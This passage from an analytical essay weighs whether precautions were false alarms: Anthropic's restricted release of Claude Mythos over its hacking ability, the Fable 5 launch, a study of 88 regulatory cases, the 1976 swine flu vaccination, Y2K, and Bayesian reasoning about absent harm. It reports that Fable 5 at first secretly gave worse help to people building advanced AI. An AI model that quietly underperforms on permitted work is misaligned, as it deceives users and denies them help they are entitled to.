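To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one.

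The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In software from 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily inspected piece of software, Mythos found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos was better than the AI tools the maintainers already had.

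So Newport was partly right about finding flaws but wrong to doubt that there had been a significant change at all. The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them also matters for the decision to restrict Mythos. Defenders gain most from finding flaws, because they can then repair them. Attackers have to turn a flaw into a working attack, and this is where Mythos made its clearest advance. Epoch AI concluded that its abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that, if everyone had them, organisations would have to repair software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

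Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, was less sure and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released a public model of the same class. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected partners at first. Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, went on general sale. If a user asked Fable 5 about hacking, biology or certain other subjects, it either refused or passed the request to a weaker model.

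Marcus took the release as proof that the fear had been a sales technique. The world had not ended, he wrote, and suddenly Mythos was "no longer too dangerous to release". But the public did not get what Anthropic had withheld in April, because Fable 5 did not itself answer requests about hacking. Anthropic had also said from the start that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had safeguards. A release on those terms does not show that the first warning was insincere, just as the end of the 1974 moratorium did not show that Berg had been insincere.

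Two months without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because only about 50 organisations had the model. GPT-5.5's release without a disaster, which sceptics cited, is weak evidence too, because by Epoch AI's measure GPT-5.5 was less capable of carrying out attacks than that model.

Anthropic warned that the safeguards on its June release were imperfect. Nearly all the software flaws were still unrepaired in April, and two months was a short time for hundreds of software teams to fix them. If they had not finished, the release was safe only to the extent that the safeguards worked. But Anthropic kept the model on its own servers, so it could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, options OpenAI gave up when it let people download GPT-2.

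Attacks after the release cannot settle the argument over Anthropic's decision by themselves either, because what they show depends on which model the attackers used. If criminals mostly use cheap models that anyone can download, then restricting Mythos did nothing to stop those attacks, though the repairs made under Glasswing may have blocked others. If they use Fable 5, the safeguards failed.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

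Anthropic had stronger commercial reasons for the restriction than OpenAI had in 2019, and Understanding AI lists several. The company was short of computing power and had already cut customers' usage at busy times. A leaked draft of its announcement described the new model as very expensive to run. By limiting access, Anthropic could control demand and set a high price, and it charged partners five times the price of its previous best model. It could also slow competitors who might learn from the model's answers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $14 billion in mid-February.

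The publicity was also valuable to Anthropic. Marcus observed that the company's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, and by September Fortune had reported on a leaked prospectus for a public share offering, which showed steep losses as well as rapid growth. The $100 million in credits was also less generous than it sounds, since it paid for potential regular customers to use Anthropic's own product.

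Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 gave critics further grounds for criticism. At first the model deliberately gave worse help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the rule so that users would know, but The Batch's writers still objected to a company using a safety measure to hinder potential competitors. This restriction is much harder to explain by a fear of hackers.

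Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) similarly accuses OpenAI of leaving the researchers' prompts and interventions out of a famous story about GPT-4, and calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". Independent experts may have their own incentives. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that security officers and the companies that sell security products have good reason to stress the worst case.

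A company can profit from a true warning, however, so its motives should affect only how much outside evidence we ask for. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on outside evidence. It gave rivals such as Google and Microsoft access to its model, though only for security work, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to protect its lead. A government institute tested the model within weeks, while OpenAI's partners reported after six months.

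In the Hacker News thread, another user asked minimaxir what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine rather than as marketing, and somebody replied that it was almost impossible. That reply was too pessimistic, at least for software. Willison could read the repaired OpenBSD code himself, so he did not need to trust Anthropic about the flaw.

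## Other claimed false alarms: 88 regulatory cases, swine flu and Y2K

The recombinant DNA moratorium, the lunar quarantine and the staged release of GPT-2 became standard examples because people argued about them, so they cannot show how often precautions prove needless. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 claimed cases of needless regulation and concluded that only four were needless. Hansen and Tickner updated the study for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

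In 2001 the agency had published a report made up entirely of cases in which governments ignored early warnings. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but got no suitable ones.

### Counting needless regulations

Hansen and his co-authors looked for cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of publications, including a book from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and a survey of "unfounded health scares".

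A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had taken measures to reduce a suspected risk from an activity and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67% to 95% confidence. If the evidence made it 60% likely that a chemical was harmless, restricting it did not count as a false positive.

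Hansen and Tickner counted bans, restrictions and warning labels as regulation, but not decisions to do more research. To judge the science, they relied on international bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, then on national agencies, and on journal articles if neither had reviewed the subject. They usually decided that a case was not a false positive when expert panels disagreed about it.

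| Category | Cases | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | 13% | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

"Too narrow a definition" means that critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others. For example, some defended nuclear power by discussing accidents and radiation leaks but left out radioactive waste. In a risk-risk trade-off, a measure against one danger creates another. Banning nitrites would have removed a source of carcinogens from bacon, but nitrites also prevent botulism.

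The four false positives were:

- **Saccharin:** the United States required warning labels in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people.
- **Food irradiation:** American regulators were reluctant to allow it, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.
- **Southern corn leaf blight:** in 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that the country should plant extra corn, because it expected the disease to destroy much of the harvest.
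- **Swine flu:** in 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.

None of the three precautions in the earlier sections is among the 88. The 1974 moratorium and the staged release of GPT-2 would not have met the definition, because the moratorium was a voluntary agreement among scientists and OpenAI is a company. The lunar quarantine might have qualified, since government agencies imposed it and scientists are now confident that the Moon is lifeless. Genetically modified organisms, which grew out of the research that worried Berg, are on the list, under "the jury is still out".

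### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought measuring false positives was an excellent idea but did not trust the study's result. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He wrote that it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and statistical links between an exposure and a disease as proof of causation. It also took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. Criteria like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the study found so few false positives.

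Hansen and his co-authors published a response in the same journal. In the 2013 update, Hansen and Tickner accept that interpreting the science is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. But they say their method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that the number of cases makes them confident in the main finding. The number of cases is a poor defence against Cox, because criteria biased in one direction will be biased that way in every case.

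Cox's objection weakens the claim that 28 of the supposedly needless regulations dealt with real dangers more than it weakens the count of four false positives. If a risk is uncertain, correcting its label moves the case to "the jury is still out" and leaves the number of false positives unchanged.

### How the definition changes the count

The result depends heavily on who has to prove what. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a strong version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. Hansen and Tickner's threshold has a similar effect, because they call a regulation needless only after scientists have shown with high confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. That can be very hard to show. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as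 probably not carcinogenic to humans.

If regulators had to prove harm instead, all 32 unresolved cases would count as needless, and the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Adding the unregulated alarms would bring it to 47, more than half, though some of those alarms may have been justified. Among the cases that the study labelled real or false, one in eight was false.

The definition of a regulatory false positive excludes false alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the warning that the MMR vaccine was linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of the warning.

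The study also tests whether a risk existed, not whether the response was proportionate, so a rule could cost far more than the damage it prevented and still not count as a false positive. Two books had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations, although most forests were not known to have suffered.

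The list of 88 contains only regulations and scares that attracted complaints, so 4 out of 88 is not the error rate of precautionary regulation either. The list omits successful rules that nobody criticised and any needless ones that nobody noticed. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with cases of ignored danger. They may be right, but they did not count the ignored dangers in the same way, and the agency had chosen its 2001 cases because they were failures to act.

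Even the four cases that qualified are not clear examples of foolishness. The corn blight returned in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had expected, but did less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known in 1977 that saccharin's effect on rats was irrelevant to people. They defend the swine flu programme in a similar way, but that defence is harder to accept because the programme itself injured people.

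### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza. One of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. David Sencer, who had chaired the committee on the Apollo quarantine, still ran the federal disease centre in Atlanta, by then called the Center for Disease Control (CDC).

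Officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter:

- A new strain usually appeared at a low level near the end of one flu season and came back in force in the next.
- No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.
- The United States had suffered epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle.
- Some scientists thought that dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy years, and nearly sixty had passed since 1918.

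Some of this reasoning was weak even at the time. An eleven-year cycle pointed to 1979, three years later. The perfect record of new strains was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because doctors could easily have missed a strain that infected a few people and died out.

When the CDC's advisory committee on vaccination met in March, most of those present wanted to vaccinate the population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. He thought doctors should be careful about putting foreign material into people's bodies, especially when they might be vaccinating 200 million people. The minutes record no real discussion of his idea. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others discussed it during a break and rejected it because too many people could fall ill before the vaccine reached them.

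Experience supported Sencer's worry. In 1957 the flu arrived earlier than expected, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses when massive outbreaks began. But stockpiling was not among the four options in his memorandum to the government, which went from leaving the matter to drug companies to a full federal programme. He recommended that Washington buy 200 million doses and that the states plan how to give them.

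President Ford consulted a group of leading experts on March 24. They voted unanimously to go ahead, though many felt he had already decided. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said later. Congress approved $135 million with little debate.

Two studies then suggested that the virus was milder than people feared. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. The other study was in monkeys. Six volunteers were too few to rule out a death rate of one in a thousand, but the results were a good reason to reconsider waiting.

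The programme vaccinated about 40 million people, a fifth of the population. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated, and the CDC suspended the programme.

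Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. The vaccinations cannot explain this, since four-fifths of Americans never had them.

The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and with legal and administrative costs the lawsuits probably cost about as much as the federal programme. But the episode also led to a nationwide disease surveillance system and much better knowledge of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

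### Was the vaccination reasonable?

Newspapers and broadcasters accused the government of incompetence and of wasting public money. Hansen and Tickner class the programme as a false positive, but they write that even with hindsight it is "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong or an overreaction, given what scientists understood and what was at stake.

The figures available in March 1976 support them. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million on it made financial sense as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% for one as costly as 1957's, or 7% for one as costly as 1968's. After the outbreak at Fort Dix, a careful official could easily have put the chance higher than that.

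The side effects alone do not overturn this argument. At the rates the CDC saw, 40 million vaccinations would have caused about 200 to 400 cases of the syndrome. If about 6% of those were fatal, as in the early reports, between 10 and 25 people died. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. About a fifth of the population received the swine flu vaccine, so if it protected half of them, it would have saved about 3,300 lives in a similar pandemic. Even at a 1% chance of such a pandemic, the expected number of lives saved would have exceeded the deaths from the vaccine, though this leaves out the patients who survived with lasting injuries.

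The better objection is that officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and injected it only if the flu returned. Nearly all the human harm came from the injections. A stockpile would have cost almost as much to produce, but it would have injured nobody unless it was used. Its weakness was the delay that Sencer feared, so the choice depended on how quickly the states could have distributed the doses. The case for waiting grew stronger as the months passed without another outbreak.

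Making the vaccine was therefore reasonable at the time. Starting vaccinations without a second outbreak is harder to defend, mainly because officials never openly compared that choice with waiting.

### The Y2K repairs

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge as a false alarm than swine flu, because the precautions may explain why so little went wrong. Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. During the 1990s people began to fear that payrolls, banks and power stations would fail together at midnight on December 31, 1999. They also worried about embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts. Often the only way to fix such a chip is to replace the equipment.

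Governments and companies responded by checking and rewriting millions of lines of code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an official estimate that the United States spent about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Private research firms put the American total between $134 billion and $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, though the higher figure came from a magazine journalist. Some of this money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, so the precaution itself cost less than these totals.

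Some computers did fail in January 2000. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, paid some bills late. Credit card companies charged some customers twice, emergency telephone lines had trouble in several places, and a spy satellite system worked less well than usual. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. In Australia, the worst reported failure on the first day was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. People quickly fixed most of the hundreds of reported problems, and none caused serious disruption.

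The committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. But for nearly two years it had urged people to prepare, and its report includes a section on its own contributions.

### Countries and firms that did little

The main case against the repairs comes from the Australian economist John Quiggin, who argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. He accepted that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but thought everyone else should have fixed faults when they appeared, as they do with other software errors.

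His best evidence is that the countries considered unprepared had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made no repairs. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Countries in Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British task force warned travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of the countries they considered unprepared.

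Defenders of the repairs have offered several reasons why this comparison could mislead:

- **The unprepared countries depended less on computers.** The Senate committee noted that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, and that American systems were more interconnected than most. Quiggin replies that this may be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the fault was commonest in old software.
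- **They borrowed other people's work.** Latecomers could use American software tools and experience, and multinational companies repaired their own foreign branches. Quiggin asks why Australia did not save money by doing the same. This is a fair question for Australia but a weaker one for the United States, since somebody had to develop the tools.
- **They did more than outsiders realised.** The committee thought it had underestimated how many repairs took place in the last two months of 1999. Some countries simply set their computers' clocks back, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready. But if such cheap measures worked, they support Quiggin's view that many organisations could have spent much less.
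- **They hid their failures.** Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. This probably explains some missing minor faults, but no government could have concealed a national power cut.

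The comparison with small firms is also limited because a shop with one personal computer is a poor guide to what would have happened to a bank with millions of lines of old code. In a survey before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults, nearly all of which the public never heard about. Quiggin takes this as proof that firms could fix faults as they arose. It also shows that the bug was common, which counts against the claim that it was a hoax.

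### What people knew before midnight

Quiggin had made his argument in print in 1999, before the outcome was known. The Australian Treasury had doubts too, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. It was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks and thought the greatest immediate danger was that businesses and consumers would lose confidence.

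Other critics spoke up only after the danger had passed. Rankin (2000) was already answering people who claimed that consultants had made up the Y2K bug in his *Rankin On Thursday* column dated January 6, 2000. Quiggin (2009) recalls in *An echo of Y2K* that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the repairs before the new year and began to mock them immediately afterwards. He invited readers to correct him if he had missed any earlier dissenters.

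The most useful evidence came from tests of embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the prediction to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times less. This result does not depend on whether the repairs worked, and it removed most of the reason to fear a sudden collapse. By then, organisations had already been spending money for several years.

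Quiggin also argued that, because he knew of no critical failure in 1999, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner, a consulting firm, had predicted that 35% of all failures would happen before January 2000. His estimate was too confident, because many large organisations had already repaired their systems by then, and accounting software that looks ahead to the next financial year is a poor test of equipment that reads the current date.

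The two sides' views are closer than their slogans. In the comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, a programmer who had worked on software for medical laboratories recalled finding faults that would have affected companies testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin agreed that such systems needed fixing. He was complaining about cases like that of an organisation whose board he sat on. It mainly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates, but was still advised to check its microwave ovens.

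The bug was real, so Y2K was not a false alarm in the way lunar germs were. Repairing hospital, bank and welfare systems in advance was reasonable, because a failure could have hurt many people before anyone fixed it. Checking everything else to the same standard was probably excessive, especially after the chip tests. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion went on each, because neither the American nor the Australian government seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards.

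## When the absence of harm counts as evidence

Quiggin and the defenders of the Y2K repairs were arguing about how likely an unprepared country would have been to have trouble if the danger had been serious. That probability determines how much anyone can learn from the absence of harm.

### Revising the odds after no harm

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence if somebody has looked, contrary to the common saying. If bears tend to leave tracks in snow, and a search around a cabin finds none, a bear is less likely to have visited. How much less likely depends on how reliably bears leave tracks.

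The same reasoning works for hazards. Let p be the probability, before any exposure, that a hazard exists. Let q be the probability that the hazard, if it exists, would have caused noticeable harm during the exposure that took place. If there is no hazard, it cannot cause any harm. People can therefore see no harm in two ways:

- The hazard exists but did not show itself, which has probability p(1 − q).
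- The hazard does not exist, which has probability 1 − p.

Together these add up to 1 − pq. To find the probability that the hazard exists after no harm has appeared, divide the first by the total:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are hazardous, so p is 10%. If q is 5%, five of the hazardous ones cause visible harm and 95 do not. Of the 995 technologies that cause no visible harm, 95 are hazardous, or about 9.5%. If q is 95%, only five of the 905 technologies that cause no visible harm are hazardous, or about 0.6%.

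The post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives two everyday examples. If a bus is due every ten minutes and none has come in half an hour, the buses are probably not running. If a suspect has not confessed, that is only weak evidence of innocence, since guilty people often don't confess either.

Under the formula, the absence of harm makes the hazard somewhat less likely unless q is zero, so a defender of a precaution cannot treat that absence as neutral, let alone as a sign of danger. But a critic who says "nothing happened" has not shown much without an estimate of q.

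### Why a working precaution hides the evidence

The value of q depends on how exposed people actually were, given any precautions. Suppose a hazard would have had a 95% chance of causing visible harm without containment, and containment removes nine-tenths of that chance, so that q is only 9.5%. If no harm appears, the probability of the hazard falls from 10% to 9.1%, whereas without containment it would have fallen to 0.6%. The better a precaution works, the less people learn about the hazard from seeing no harm. Stephens makes a similar point about a friend who covers up bear tracks. If the friend is staying at the cabin, snow without tracks is no longer evidence that there was no bear.

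q is higher when a precaution is leaky. NASA opened the Apollo capsules at sea, so any microbe able to overrun the ocean had a chance to do so. None did, which adds a little to the evidence that no such microbe existed, though direct tests of lunar samples had already provided much more.

A critic should therefore look for exposure that the precaution did not affect, as Quiggin did when he pointed to countries that had made few repairs. Defenders need evidence too, because the absence of harm does not prove that their precaution prevented any. In the example with strong containment, there was probably no hazard, and the chance that one existed and containment stopped it from causing harm is less than 9%.

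### Direct tests, long exposure and short exposure

A direct test can make q high in a few weeks, because researchers create the conditions in which a hazard would appear. NASA's scientists did this by putting lunar dust into animals and cultures. But the result applies most clearly to what the researchers tested, such as the weakened bacteria in NIH's polyoma experiment.

Long exposure without apparent harm can also provide evidence of safety, though more slowly. Laboratories have used recombinant DNA for decades, mostly under light restrictions, and an epidemic caused by ordinary gene splicing would very probably have become obvious by now. This record is weaker evidence about a rare illness in a single worker, which a doctor could easily attribute to something else.

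When exposure is short or poorly monitored, q is low. For example, OpenAI had eleven weeks to watch for misuse of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 before it released the full model.

Researchers who study the side effects of drugs have the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) advises reviewers to ask how rigorously each study's investigators looked for harm. Studies that use active surveillance or checklists report substantially more side effects than studies that rely on patients to mention them. Investigators in a trial may measure a drug's benefits carefully but learn about its harms from a questionnaire that few patients returned. They may also have excluded the patients most likely to be harmed.

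The strength of the evidence also depends on who reports. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglary with one where only 10% have answered. The first is much better evidence that burglary is rare, provided people are telling the truth. Some governments' reports on Y2K were untruthful.

### The rule of three

When many similar trials, such as operations or flights, have all passed without harm, statisticians use the rule of three to limit how large the risk could plausibly be. After n such trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n.

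The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial has the same risk r, the chance that all n go well is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − r)ⁿ. The bound is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.00.
3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

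Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves 100 low-risk patients to ordinary ones. None has a cardiac arrest or other mishap. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk is still 3%, because at that risk there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 100 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered the rule as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in a series of keyhole operations.

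The rule is inaccurate with fewer than about 30 trials. With ten, for example, it gives 30% when the exact bound is 26%. People must also be able to notice the harm if it happens, and the trials must be comparable and independent. A thousand days without computer failures before January 1, 2000 would have been little evidence of what computers would do on that date. Computers running the same program were not independent trials either, since one fault could have stopped them all.

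In 1978 Berg cited 250 uneventful studies. If each study counts as one trial, the upper bound on the risk of harm is 1.2% per study. NIH was funding more than 1,000 projects by 1980, so a risk of that size would have meant about a dozen harmful projects. This calculation is rough because the studies used different genes and many took place under containment. But it suggests that the 250 studies were weaker evidence than they sounded, and that the tests in which volunteers swallowed K-12 were a better reason for confidence.

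A large trial can still include few patients from a particular group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a trial has 3,000 patients, only 150 of them over eighty, and none is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.1% for the whole trial and 2% for the oldest patients.

#### Why the upper bound is not the best estimate

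The bound is easily mistaken for an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. But there was no particular reason to think the new agent was so much worse. If doctors start with an expected risk of 0.15% and are 95% sure that the true risk is below 0.75%, the 167 clean results lower their expected risk to 0.022% and their upper bound to 0.11%.

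A worst-case figure can even make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to be ill, her father and his colleagues needed to know how often the test flagged healthy babies. The rule of three put the upper bound for this rate at 3 in 13,000, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. That was about a third of the 5.3% chance implied by their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000.

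Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should be candid about the full range of possibilities instead of choosing a pessimistic number. In an argument about a precaution, this means that a defender should not present the upper bound as the likely risk, and a critic should not treat a count of zero as proof that the risk is zero.

### What a quiet outcome shows about the person who gave the warning

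Suppose two scientists disagree about an experiment. One says it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the other says 0.01%. The experiment goes ahead and nothing bad happens. The first scientist gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 99.99%, so the result only slightly favours the second. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should now put the chance that the second is right at 50.2%. It would take about 300 similar experiments without a disaster for the evidence to favour the second scientist by 20 to 1, while a single disaster would favour the first by 100 to 1.

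One harmless outcome is little reason to ridicule a forecast, unless the forecaster had said that disaster was likely. If someone gave a 90% chance of harm with no precaution in place, and no harm occurred under those conditions, that is real evidence against the forecast.

A run of failed warnings is more revealing than a single one. Baron and Hershey note that people can learn from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, as they can learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. Suppose one source issues 50 unrelated warnings and gives each a 10% chance of coming true. If those estimates were right, the chance that none came true would be only 0.5%. If none does, listeners should conclude that the source exaggerates. By the rule of three, though, as many as 6% of its warnings might still come true, which could be enough to justify a precaution that takes little time or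 money.

The list has to be complete, because critics tend to leave out the warnings that came true. It should also exclude cases in which a precaution may have prevented the harm. Marcus's charge of repeated scaremongering rested mainly on GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. Even if neither led to any harm, two failed warnings would be unsurprising. A forecaster who correctly gave each of two unrelated dangers a 10% chance would see neither happen 81% of the time.

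### When a precaution pays

A decision-maker cannot wait for the outcome before choosing. On average, a precaution pays if:

p × share of the harm averted × loss > cost

Here p is the chance that the harm would happen without the precaution, and the cost includes everything people give up for the precaution. The figures below are invented.

| Precaution | Chance of harm | Share averted | Loss | Expected saving | Cost | Does it pay? |
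|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight containment | 1% | 90% | $10 billion | $90 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Leaky containment | 1% | 20% | $10 billion | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| Leaky but cheap containment | 1% | 20% | $10 billion | $20 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Leaky containment, certain harm | 100% | 20% | $200 million | $40 million | $50 million | No |

In the last row the danger is certain, but the precaution still fails the test because most of the harm happens anyway. Knowing whether a hazard exists is therefore not enough to judge whether a precaution was justified.

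Tight containment is worth its cost even though, in 99 cases out of 100, no harm would have occurred without it. A government that faced 100 separate dangers like this one would spend $5 billion on containment and avert, on average, $9 billion of harm, even as critics correctly pointed to about 99 precautions that had prevented nothing.

The test also explains why false alarms and missed dangers do not deserve equal weight. Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* discusses an argument that the economist Talbot Page made in 1978 about toxic chemicals. If regulators wrongly treat a chemical as catastrophic, society loses its modest benefits, but if they wrongly treat it as harmless, society suffers the catastrophe. Page complained that conventional statistics guards mainly against the less harmful mistake, because researchers start by assuming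 there is no effect and need strong evidence to conclude otherwise.

Adelman suggests reversing this assumption with equivalence testing, in which a product counts as harmful until the data show that any harm is below an agreed limit. This can require a lot of data. Under the rule of three, researchers need about 3,000 uses without an injury to meet a limit of one injury per 1,000 uses. A limit of one in a million requires three million, which makes testing the hazard directly much more attractive than waiting. Page's argument also depends on the benefits being modest. As Adelman acknowledges, overregulation sometimes does more harm than underregulation.

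### What a delay can buy

A delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the activity itself safer, because people may learn something before they commit. Suppose a company expects a product to bring $100 million in benefits, but there is a 5% chance that the product has a hidden defect that would cause $1 billion of irreversible damage. The company could launch now, or it could spend $10 million on a delay to test for the defect and cancel the launch if the test finds it.

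| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Launch now | $50 million |
| Cancel | $0 |
| Delay, with a test that always finds the defect | $85 million |
| Delay, with a test that finds it half the time | $62.5 million |
| Delay, but learn nothing | $40 million |

Delaying the launch is better than launching immediately if the test would find the defect more than about 22% of the time, assuming the test never flags a sound product as defective. If nobody learns anything during the delay, launching immediately is better, however serious the defect may be.

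Waiting is valuable mostly because a company can launch a delayed product later but cannot undo the damage from one it launched too soon. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-2, although it could have used its delay to learn more.

A pause can also hinder learning if, like the 1974 moratorium, it covers experiments that would test the hazard. Allowing those experiments under strict containment can make a pause much more useful.

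### Is some hindsight rational?

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks people are too quick to dismiss hindsight. His paper *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* gives two reasons why learning an outcome can rationally change our view of what the earlier evidence supported.

First, an outcome is a clue to what only the decision-makers knew, as Baron and Hershey also accept. Evidence usually points towards the truth, so a train derailment is some reason to think that a long-serving railway employee had seen signs of danger that a jury never hears about.

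Second, even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure how to read it. Hedden imagines a person trying to work out from raw data whether exposure to a chemical causes a rare cancer. The person can't remember how to write part of the formula. One version gives a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other 0.1%. If an exposed patient then develops the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right.

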